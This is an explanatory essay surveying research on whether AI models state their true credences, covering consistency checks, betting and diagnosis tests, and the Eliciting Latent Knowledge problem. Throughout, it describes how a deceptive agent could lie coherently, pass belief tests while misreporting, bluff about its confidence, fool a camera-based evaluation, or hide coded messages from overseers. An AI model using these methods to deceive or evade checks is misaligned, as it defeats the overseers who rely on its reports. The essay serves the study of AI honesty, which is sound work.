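Fluri and colleagues suggested that consistency checks might detect lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. A careless liar would be easy to catch. Suppose a disloyal agent believes there is a 0.5 probability that a patient will tolerate treatment A. It reports 0.9, but in another session it reports a 0.5 probability that the patient won't tolerate it. A gambler can sell the agent half a ticket on each claim for a total of 0.7 and pay out 0.5 whichever claim is true, for a sure profit of 0.2.

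That much incoherence would stand out in a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B, but Mistral Small 3.2 averaged about the same amount on stock forecasts, where it had no obvious reason to lie. Investigators should therefore compare an agent's incoherence with its own incoherence on similar questions where it has nothing to gain.

A more capable liar can answer every question as if it had seen one extra piece of evidence. To turn a credence of 0.5 into 0.9, the agent can imagine a trial result that is nine times as likely when the patient tolerates A as when the patient doesn't. If it updates on that result by Bayes' theorem, its answers will be coherent, because a rational agent that had really seen the result would have the same credences. Lying this way takes little more than answering hypothetical questions, which language models do all the time. As models get better at updating, they will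 also get better at it.

Coordination is harder. If every question comes in a separate session, each copy of the agent must notice that the question bears on the lie and imagine the same evidence. Suppose an investigator asks one copy how likely the patient is to have a positive blood test. The test is again positive for 60% of patients who can't tolerate A and 20% of those who can. The agent's real answer is 0.4. If the copy gives that answer, it contradicts the other copy's answer of 0.9, which implies a 0.24 chance of a positive test.

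If the copy keeps to the lie and says 0.24, the investigator can test that false forecast. About 40 of 100 such patients will test positive, and the chance of at least 40 would be less than one in 1,000 if 0.24 were right. The agent could instead say 0.4 and make its answers consistent by claiming that 38% of patients who tolerate A test positive, but medical records would show that the real figure is 20%.

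Coherence is therefore most useful as evidence of honesty when investigators can connect the claim they care about to claims they can check, and can ask about each one separately. It is much less useful for a claim with few such connections, such as whether a drug will cause a rare side effect after twenty years with no earlier symptoms. A disloyal agent could lie consistently about that with almost no effort.

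## Clinical decisions: do models act on the probabilities they state?

Even if an agent's answers are perfectly coherent, an observer can compare them with its actions. If the disloyal agent reports a credence of 0.9 but chooses as if its credence were 0.5, the mismatch may reveal that it is disloyal. Honest agents need the same check, because a doctor who relies on a model's stated probabilities will want to know whether the model acts on them.

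### From a bet to a credence

Betting is the oldest way to make the comparison. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if an event happens costs *m* dollars, and a bettor with credence *p* has $100. A bettor who wants as much money as possible on average should stake all of it on the event if *p* is above *m*, and all of it against the event if *p* is below *m*. The bet then shows only which side of the price the credence is on, so an observer has to vary the price to learn more. A bettor whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth reveals more with a single bet. If *p* is above *m*, its best stake, which gamblers call the Kelly bet, is the fraction

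$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of its money. An observer can work backwards to *p* = *m* + *f*(1 − *m*). A stake of $18.30 at a price of 0.454, for example, reveals a credence of about 0.554.

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven language models bet in line with their own forecasts. The models gave probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. In a separate session, each model saw the market's probability and had to bet as an expert trader with linear or logarithmic utility. No model matched the side of its bet to its own forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models would have come closer to their best bets by never betting at all.

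Arithmetic errors don't explain the result for the stronger models. When the market mispriced a fair coin, GPT-4o and two Gemini models staked exactly the right amount every time. Random error doesn't explain the result well either, since the sides a model chose under the two utility functions were about 90% correlated.

The market price may explain some of these reversals. A model that forecasts 0.8 and then sees a price of 0.5 has evidence that other people disagree, and it may sensibly lower its estimate to 0.65. But that should only make its bet smaller, because betting against the event would make sense only if its estimate fell below the market price. If its forecast was 0.52, a tiny drop in its estimate would reverse the bet, and a count of reversals treats that the same as a reversal from 0.9.

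Pal and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are right. Their questions may have missed the confidence the model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence. Across their experiments, better-calibrated models were hardly more consistent (average rank correlation 0.17). Training a model to state accurate probabilities, as Damani and colleagues did, therefore might not make it act on them. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found a similar mismatch between models' stated beliefs and their moves in a variant of chess with hidden information.

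A bet reveals a credence only if the bettor cares about the payoffs, and here the models were told in their prompts that no real money was involved. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work by Yamin and others in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the user's. Some models may also not understand the request. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4o gave even odds 81% of the time when asked for fair odds on its own answers.

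A model may also bluff when others can see its bet. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that debating models expressed with the confidence in their private reasoning. The two differed most often when the bets were public, in about 20% of the cases where the reasoning contained a figure. Some models wrote that they were stating a different confidence for strategic reasons.

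### Two tests that need no payoffs

Yamin and colleagues avoid these difficulties by assuming nothing about the model's preferences. They describe a patient and ask the model how likely the patient is to have a disease, then ask for a diagnosis in a separate session. They know whether the patient really has the disease. They then test whether some near-rational agent whose real credences were the reported probabilities could have made the same choices.

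A perfectly rational agent always takes the best option. A near-rational agent takes each option *a* with some probability *q*ₐ, and these probabilities maximise

$$\sum_a q_a\,EU_a - C(q)$$

where EUₐ is the option's expected utility by the agent's own credence and C is a convex penalty, which can make it costly to put all the probability on one option. Different penalties describe agents that make random errors or that hesitate to depart from a habit.

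The *sufficiency test* checks whether a model's reported probability reflects all the information about the patient's health that the model used. If it does, the model's choice should not help predict whether the patient is ill once we know the reported probability. Suppose a model reports a 60% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 60 of them have it, so the reports are calibrated. The model diagnosed the disease in 50 of these patients, of whom 40 had it, and ruled it out in the other 50, of whom 20 had it. It evidently used information that its reports left out. Predicting from the reports alone gives an average squared error of 0.24, and adding the diagnoses reduces it by 17%, to 0.20.

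The *monotonicity test* checks whether a model's choices depend on the probabilities it reports. As the reported probability of disease rises, the choices should shift steadily towards options that are worth more if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With two options, this means diagnosing the disease more often. But the models could also defer, and it isn't obvious where deferring ranks. Yamin and colleagues therefore assign each option a number for this difference in value, and search for numbers whose average across the model's choices rises with the reported probability. If no numbers work, no near-rational agent whose credences matched the reports could have made those choices.

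A near-rational agent that reports honestly must pass both tests. What it knows about a patient's health affects its choice only through its credence that the patient is ill, so among patients to whom it assigns the same credence, its choices are unrelated to who is ill. A higher credence also makes the options that suit ill patients more attractive to it.

Neither test is enough alone. A model that reported random probabilities and made random choices would pass the sufficiency test, because its choices would carry no information. The model that reported 60% for two groups it could distinguish might pass the monotonicity test, if it diagnosed heart disease more often when it reported a higher probability.

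If a model passes both tests, though, no analysis of its reports, its choices and the truth could distinguish it from an agent that truly holds the reported credences. Because the model's choices shift steadily with its reported probability, there are utilities and a penalty that would lead such an agent to choose each option exactly as often as the model does at each reported probability. And because the model's choices carry no information about the truth beyond what is in its reports, the agent would also produce the same combinations of report, choice and truth.

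Yamin and colleagues say that passing the tests is "closer to failing to falsify the belief report than to proving" it, and that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. Suppose the disloyal agent inflates its credence by the same rule for every patient, multiplying the odds by nine, so that it reports 0.9 when it believes 0.5 and 0.5 when it believes 0.1. An agent that imagined the same favourable trial result for every patient would do this. Each report still corresponds to a single credence, so the agent's choices add no information beyond the reports. The reports also keep the same order as the credences, so its choices still shift steadily as the reports rise. The agent therefore passes both tests while lying about every patient. Comparing its reports with patient outcomes would eventually show that the reports were too high, but wouldn't show why.

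### Results on four diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues took cases of structural heart disease from hospital heart records and cases of diabetes from a US telephone survey. For fever and infant colic, they used probabilistic models that a paediatrics expert had built. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning effort, with 200 cases for each diagnosis and five repetitions.

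All 16 combinations of model and diagnosis failed the sufficiency test. To see how much the models had left out of their reports, the researchers measured how much each model's choice improved a prediction of the truth, as in the example of the 100 patients.

| Model | Average reduction in squared error from adding the choice | Diagnoses, out of four, that clearly passed the monotonicity test |
|---|---|---|
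| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 |

The stronger models' reports therefore included most of the information they used, and in several combinations the improvement was indistinguishable from zero. Heart disease was the exception, with an average reduction of 16% across the models and 22% even for DeepSeek-R1. Recalibrating the reports did not remove the failures.

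Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed the monotonicity test. Six gave no clear result, including all four for diabetes, and Llama 4 Scout clearly failed on fever.

A model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. When the researchers repeated a question, the reported probability typically varied by about 0.1. If a model assesses the patient afresh in each session, its choice in one session will sometimes reflect information that its reported probability in the other did not.

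The test also assumes that the model's values depend only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease more readily in older patients because it treats missing the disease as worse for them. If older patients are ill more often than its reports imply, its diagnoses will carry information about who is ill beyond what its reports contain, even though those reports were sincere. Yamin and colleagues chose to count values that vary with the patient as part of the model's belief, because nothing observable distinguishes them from beliefs about the patient.

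Models that did well on these tests did not necessarily obey the laws of probability, so a model that acts on the probabilities it states may still accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss (a Dutch book).

### One belief behind sixteen answers

If each report is noisy, combining many answers should give a better estimate of a credence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

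Three of the questions asked for the probability in different forms, and the other 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of those decisions came in sets of three that should be equivalent. In one set, the model had to:

- screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease was at least 10%;
- decide whether to screen, if missing a case cost nine times as much as an unnecessary screening;
- accept or decline a bet that gained nine points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise.

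The bet has an expected value of 9*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.1, so a model that maximises expected points should give the same answer all three times.

Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single hidden number *z*, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For decision *j*, the chance of a yes depends on *z* through

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

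with β positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. The model's stated probability sets the scale, because the formula assumes that it equals *z* on average.

If a model acts as though it has beliefs, *z* should predict answers that weren't used to estimate it. For the most capable models, it did. Estimates of *z* from the three probability questions predicted the decisions, and estimates from the decisions predicted the probability answers. These predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They stayed accurate when the formula was fitted to two of the three wordings, or two of the three domains, and applied to the remaining one. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable.

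In the best models, asking for a single probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all the other available answers. This is encouraging evidence that we can learn a model's credence by asking, at least where the model has nothing to gain from its answer.

These results look much better than those of Pal and colleagues, partly because the best models were newer. The standard is also more forgiving, since a model can rank cases consistently and still act at the wrong threshold. Weaker models often did this. They tended to require a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. For example, such a model might put an event at 60% and still decline a bet at two to one. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, and suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold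 them as probabilities. The strongest models acted close to the thresholds in their instructions, however the researchers worded them.

Such thresholds can reveal a lie that would pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. Suppose again that the disloyal agent multiplies its odds by nine in its reports, but obeys an instruction to act when the probability is at least 10%. When it believes 10% it reports 50%, so an observer would see it act only when it reports at least 50%, rather than the instructed 10%. Weaker models show similar gaps with no apparent reason to lie, so the gap would be grounds for suspicion but not proof. The agent could also close the gap by deciding as if its inflated figures were true, and it would lose nothing by doing so on hypothetical cases.

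### A wrong belief or a wrong choice

When a model's decision is bad, Sun and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. *Belief loss* is what the principal would lose if the model made the best choice given its reported credence. The *optimisation residual* is whatever the model's actual choice adds to that loss. They calculate both using the probability that the evidence supports.

Splitting the loss into belief loss and a residual separates the mistaken agent from the disloyal one, as long as both report honestly. When the evidence supports a probability of 0.5, treatment A is worth 0.5 and treatment B is worth 0.7. The mistaken agent reports 0.9 and picks A, as its report implies, so its entire loss of 0.2 is belief loss. The disloyal agent reports 0.5 and picks A anyway, so its entire loss of 0.2 is residual. If the disloyal agent also reports 0.9, its figures are identical to the mistaken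 agent's. Sun and colleagues say they don't assume that a model's reports reflect its true beliefs.

Recent models were tested on invented data for which the correct probability could be calculated. With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 made no errors on simple problems, but without reasoning it often chose poorly given the probabilities it reported. When GPT-5.5 was given the probability, it reliably chose the best action with medium effort, and did so 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. So when the model reasons, a mismatch between its reported probability and its choice probably arises because it bases the choice on a different probability.

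*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence was informative, but that the models kept answering questions even when heavy penalties for wrong answers made abstaining the better choice.

Training can create such mismatches without any intent to deceive. When Sun and colleagues rewarded a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, only for good decisions, its decisions improved substantially but its reported probabilities barely improved. The model may have learned to go from evidence to action without using whatever produces its reported probabilities. Rewarding accurate probabilities on some examples and good decisions on others improved both. If developers train agents only on results, the agents' stated probabilities may therefore not explain what they do.

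Agreement between a model's stated probabilities and its choices can also mislead, because the model may base the stated probability on a choice it has already made. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, suggests that a model's stated confidence may partly measure how firmly it has settled on an answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence also influences what a model does. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in separate sessions, which at least stops a model from adjusting its stated probability to suit a decision it has just made.

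### Beliefs that differ between runs

Using separate sessions has its own drawback, because the model may not hold the same belief in both. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had the model write five independent pieces of reasoning without stating a probability. They then continued from each piece five times and asked for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

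A model's answers in one run still helped to predict its decisions in another, so the runs had a good deal in common. But answers from the same run generally predicted those decisions better, sometimes much better.

Philosophers disagree about whether a model's beliefs belong to the trained network, to a single run of it together with the text so far, or to a persona that the network adopts. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, asks whether a model with several personas is better described as a platform that simulates several agents or as one agent whose beliefs underlie all the personas. If it is one agent, contradictions between personas might show that its beliefs are incoherent.

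Belief-relative alignment usually depends on the beliefs of the run that made the decision. Suppose one run reasons its way to a credence of 0.8 that a patient will tolerate treatment A, and another reaches 0.6 from the same records. If treatment B is worth 0.7, the first run should prescribe A and the second should prescribe B, and both would be aligned. An investigator who asked a fresh copy might get 0.6 and wrongly conclude that the run that prescribed A acted against its beliefs.

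The copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw the original run's evidence without its earlier context may not have shared its beliefs. It would be better to restart the model from its log at the moment of the decision, as Anthropic did in its investigations, and question it at that point.

### Is being predictable enough?

According to *interpretationism*, having beliefs amounts to this kind of predictive success. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes the view to the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Smolin and Wilder quote a version by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If that is right and the predictions are good enough, the most capable models in the study have beliefs about kidney patients and werewolves.

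Wilder adds that predictability alone isn't enough. A clock is predictable, but we can predict it without attributing beliefs to it. The predictions have to work by treating the system as at least somewhat rational, which for Dennett includes assuming that it believes roughly what it ought to, given its information and purposes.

That assumption is risky when the question is whether an agent made an honest mistake. If an interpreter assumes that the mistaken agent believes what it should, they will attribute to it a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.9, and must then explain its prescription by bad aims. Observing more of the agent's behaviour can correct this. For example, if someone points out the agent's error, a switch to treatment B is more likely if the mistake was honest than if the agent has bad aims. But if the loyal and callous agents would make the same choices in every situation,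 including choices about what to say, an interpretationist would have no grounds for saying that they believed different things.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that sceptics can accept all of these results and still deny that models have beliefs. One might reasonably want to know what happens inside the system as well. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both internal representations and dispositions to act.

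Another objection is that a model's behaviour may be weak evidence of its beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can infer a dog's beliefs about unattended food from what it does, but that it is much less clear what drives a language model has, if any. In conversation, a model also has no sharp line between acting and speaking. This applies to every study in this section that asked for a diagnosis or a bet, because the "decision" was a line of text and nothing happened as a result. A sceptic could say that the models had only learned to write answers that are consistent with each other. Agents that run software or spend money would be a better test.

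Jessica Hullman (2026), in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, describes a talk where an audience member objected to the word "beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people believe either, or whether their beliefs are consistent. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfect coherence from a machine. It helps less with the problem of drives, because we usually have a better idea of what people want.

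Interpretationism allows a model's other behavior to count as evidence against what it says it believes. Suppose the disloyal agent says 0.9 whenever a doctor asks, but won't bet on a patient tolerating treatment A at worse than even odds when it thinks nobody will connect the bet with its prescriptions. The hypothesis that it believes 0.5 and wants its fee predicts both its statements and its bets, while the hypothesis that it believes 0.9 predicts only its statements. But to conclude that it believes 0.5, an interpretationist would have to observe the agent in a situation where it saw no reason to keep lying.

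## A guarded diamond: training an AI to report what it knows

A disloyal agent may never think it is unobserved, so it would be better to train AI systems to report their beliefs honestly. But this training requires someone to grade the answers, and often nobody can grade the answers we most need from an AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its name (ELK for short) and illustrated it with a story about a diamond.

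### The vault

The diamond is in a building with a camera and machinery for stopping thieves. The machinery is too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI does it. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

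A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Some sequences of actions might replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the search could pick one of these as easily as one that stops the thief. This could happen even if the AI has no goal of getting the diamond stolen, as long as it chooses actions by how the video looks.

Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the AI what happened than have the owner keep installing cameras, which could put people in an arms race with their own security system. If the predictor correctly expects the camera to still show a diamond after a thief tampers with the camera, its calculations must take the tampering into account. So they add a *reporter*, a component that takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

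"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" doesn't define knowledge, but it describes what would be convincing evidence that the AI knew its answer was wrong. Some feature of the AI's internal activity would reliably track whether the diamond was there, that feature would make the AI's predictions more accurate, and the AI would understand the question. The questions are about the diamond, not about what the AI is trying to do, so honest answers might not reveal its intent.

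### Two reporters with the same score

To train the reporter, the owner lets a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. People watch the videos and answer the questions, and the training rewards the reporter for giving the same answers. The owner hopes the reporter will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the human each reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is. The *direct translator* is a reporter that searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and gives its location in human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the video to infer what a person who saw them would conclude.

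| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets in | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | empty pedestal | no | no | yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and fakes the picture | diamond | no | yes | no |

The two reporters get the same score in training when the human answers are all correct, so the score gives no reason to expect that training will produce the direct translator. Human errors give the human simulator a higher score. Suppose people misjudge 100 of 10,000 training videos. The human simulator copies their mistakes and matches all 10,000 answers, while the direct translator matches only 9,900.

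Perfect labels have a drawback too for anyone who wants to judge an AI by its own beliefs. If a thief fools the predictor but not the people, the direct translator is penalised for reporting the predictor's false belief. Training on correct labels therefore favours a reporter that corrects the predictor's errors, and such a reporter could make an honestly mistaken agent look disloyal.

### Remedies and counterexamples

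Christiano and colleagues test remedies by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training would produce the human simulator or something just as bad. One coherent example defeats a proposal, however unlikely the example is. A remedy that fails this test might still work on every system anyone builds, but they chose such a strict standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems could fail with little warning on much more capable ones.

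One proposal is for a person to run the vault during training and try to fool observers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that people could discover. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. An observer happens to check flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the answers, a reporter that imitates the observer will get this case wrong, while the direct translator will get it right.

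Unfortunately, a reporter could also simulate a very thorough human who checks all 100 flaws. It would do as well in training as the direct translator, and would fail only when the AI used an attack that no human could have thought of, perhaps one that corrupts the camera's memory through some little-known behaviour of transistors. Giving the humans AI research assistants would force the reporter to simulate a more capable human. But training a predictor may be a more efficient way to discover such facts than any science people can follow, so the AI could still know of attacks that the humans would miss.

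Another approach is to penalise the way the human simulator produces its answers. Training could penalise computation, since the human simulator has to go through a person's whole chain of reasoning about the video, which seems slow. This fails if the predictor's model of the world is so large that translating from it is even slower. A more refined penalty would apply to reporters that rely on results the predictor computes late. The predictor computes that the thief has taken the diamond before it computes everything the camera will show afterwards, so the direct translator can answer early, while the human simulator seems to need the finished video.

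The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers as soon as it knows either the truth or what people will believe will therefore say that the diamond is safe, and it can be faster than the direct translator.

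Consistency checks between answers face a similar objection, because a reporter could learn to give whatever answers pass them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, but they admit that their argument is far from conclusive and think it quite possible that some check would make honesty the easiest way to pass.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered money for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The prizes went to proposals that survived all the counterexamples published by then, and the organisation then found a new counterexample to each main family of proposals.

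Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. Two situations can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, whereas the direct translator's answers differ. So the training could reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

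A reporter can earn that reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers. Suppose a well-informed person who watched a reassuring video would still see a 5% chance of a hidden theft. The reporter can then announce a theft in an effectively random 5% of such cases. If there are 10,000 of these videos and 500 hidden thefts, it will report about 500 thefts, but only about 25 of those reports will be correct. Its answers vary with the internal state, seem plausible to people and have the right overall frequency, but they carry no information about whether any particular diamond was stolen.

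A better idea was to reward the reporter when a second AI could use its answers to work out the predictor's internal state. Random answers would be of little use if the second AI had limited computing power. But the two AIs could develop a code, with the reporter hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Developers could restrict the wording and the range of questions. But when people suspect tampering, there are many questions the video can't settle, including whether any tampering took place, and the reporter could still use its answers to those questions as code.

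Other entrants proposed training a model on answers from better and better evaluators, labeling each evaluator's quality, and then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would give. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator that is somewhat better than any in the training data but can still be fooled. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a method of this kind on a small scale in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a Qwen model to classify a user's answers to one-digit addition problems as right or wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated.

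When the researchers then specified an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels. The model learned to use the labels in six of nine runs. This is encouraging, but some of the training examples already gave a higher reward for the right answer. The researchers also knew which flaw to name in the label, which nobody would know in the vault.

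The problem may still be solvable. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a solution exists even for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

### Honesty as a best guess

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) replaced the paper game with definitions and proofs. It represents the world as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and includes the agent's answer and training reward among the variables. The agent has its own version of the diagram, which may be wrong.

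In their main example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Somebody asks whether the sun was shining, which no instrument recorded. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess. If it has observed *o*, its answer *y* is honest when no other value is more probable in its own model:

$$\Pr_A(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y$$

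For instance, if the AI gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, and rain and fog 0.2 each, the honest answer is "sunshine".

Friedl and colleagues chose this definition partly because language models usually make assertions rather than state probabilities. But an honest "yes, this patient will tolerate treatment A" shows only that the agent's credence is at least 0.5, and an aligned agent needs a credence of 0.7 to prescribe A. To find out whether the agent's credence is that high, an investigator would have to ask for the probability itself and use a different definition of an honest reply.

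Honest answers can be false. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats it, he is honest but mistaken. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he believes somebody has bribed them. When he overrules a correct call, he is also honest, because his answer matches his own model of the match. His position is like the mistaken agent's.

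Honest answers and true ones are the same when the agent's information settles the question, which rules out the unlucky referee, and the agent is capable enough, which rules out the suspicious one. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Let δ be the largest amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible policy's, across a wide range of changes to its environment. Richens and Everitt showed that an agent with a small δ must have a nearly accurate causal model, whose probabilities are wrong by at most *k*δ for some constant *k*. If the agent's information settles the question, the correct probability of the true answer is 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − *k*δ. When *k*δ is below one half, the true answer is always the agent's best guess.

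Rewarding true answers is then the same as rewarding honest ones. It also gives less capable agents an incentive to be honest. If video review checks every call and a referee wants the reward for correct ones, he does best by calling what he thinks most likely happened.

This resembles paying a forecaster under a proper scoring rule, but solving ELK also requires a system that stays honest after training, when nobody checks or rewards its answers.

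### What correct feedback can't guarantee

The weather AI's developers can't see whether the sun was shining either, so they reward answers that match their own best guess. Suppose they always conclude that the sun shone on warm, rainy days, when it shone on only 30% of them. On such a day, an AI that has learned both facts gets no reward for the honest answer, "no sun", and full reward for "sun".

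Friedl and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the evaluator's mistakes are learnable, meaning that on some training questions the agent's best guess about the truth would differ from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Every agent that earns the highest possible expected reward will then give the evaluator's answer. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*, a broader term than "human simulator" because the evaluator can also be an automated grader.

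Random mistakes do less damage. If the developers judged correctly 90% of the time and their errors were random, an AI that gave "no sun" a probability of 0.7 would expect a reward of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for the honest answer and 0.34 for the opposite answer.

The theorem also applies only to agents that maximize their training reward, and real training often stops short of that. Harris and colleagues point to experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. The errors that remain are likely to be those that a simple rule could predict.

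Developers could respond by training only on questions they are sure to judge correctly. Friedl and colleagues' main theorem shows that this may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training is *indifferent* between agents that perform perfectly on the training data.

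The proof compares an agent that aims to give the true answer with one that aims to match the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right during training, both agents give the same answers and perform perfectly. They give different answers when the evaluator is wrong. Training favours neither agent, so it could produce either.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every verdict is right, the AI might learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would approve. The difference would matter only when the code had a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see.

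The paper's title is stronger than its theorem. The paper defines training as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. So the theorem rules out a guarantee based on behaviour alone, but it doesn't show that training is likely to fail. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so training may well produce an honest agent if honest reporting is simpler than imitating the evaluator. Developers who rely on this need a reason to think that honest reporting is simpler for their system, and Christiano and colleagues' counterexamples describe systems for which it isn't.

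The results rest on several assumptions:

- The agent and its developers use the same variables, so that both have a concept of sunshine.
- Each question clearly refers to one variable and asks for its value. Questions about what causes what are excluded.
- The agent is never wrong about what it directly observes.
- In the theorems on learnable mistakes and on when honesty and truth coincide, the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. A published forecast that could start a bank run would not qualify.

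Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier, so dropping them is unlikely to restore the guarantee.

### When the AI has different concepts

An AI and its developers may not share the same variables, which Christiano and colleagues call an *ontology mismatch*. An AI might think in terms of atoms where people think of solid objects. It might use principles about the spread of ideas to predict how a society will change, without representing what any individual wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier cases, in which an AI's internal concepts have no short description in human terms.

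A mismatch is a problem for the definition of belief-relative alignment too, because its formula requires the agent and the principal to divide the world into the same states. If an agent's credences are about molecules and the patient cares about feeling well, someone must specify which arrangements of molecules count as feeling well before the formula gives an answer.

It can also be unclear what an honest answer would be. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but the people questioning it blame miasma, a kind of bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma in the room. If the virus spread there, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because people use the word for whatever causes such outbreaks. If someone had instead poisoned the guests one by one, the AI should say no.

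They don't insist on the right answer in such borderline cases, only that the reporter avoid plainly wrong answers to ordinary questions. They call this *narrow* elicitation. An AI that represents the world as constantly changing fields can still say that a chair is the same one as a minute ago. If somebody has swapped the chair for an identical copy, saying that nothing has happened to it would be plainly wrong. Christiano and colleagues think narrow elicitation may be enough for safety, because people who remain safe and well informed about ordinary things can work out the harder questions later. That seems a sensible place to start, but even a narrow reporter needs a correct translation of words like "diamond" and "safe".

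### Feedback from internal activity

The theorem concerns training that depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out training that also uses what happens inside the system. The Alignment Research Center had already said in 2022, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that better data would probably not be enough, and that developers would need to "open up the black box". Friedl and colleagues suggest studying feedback from internal activity in future work, but they don't prove that it would succeed.

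In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used such feedback to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, to make fewer false claims. They had a stronger model with web search label the factual claims in Gemma's answers and judge Gemma's attempts to retract or correct the false ones. They then trained probes to predict those judgements from Gemma's internal activity, and used the probes' scores for retractions and corrections as a training reward. With the probes still running, the trained model was 58% less likely to make false claims than the original. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model making fewer false claims unprompted, and the rest came from the corrections and their effect on the text that followed.

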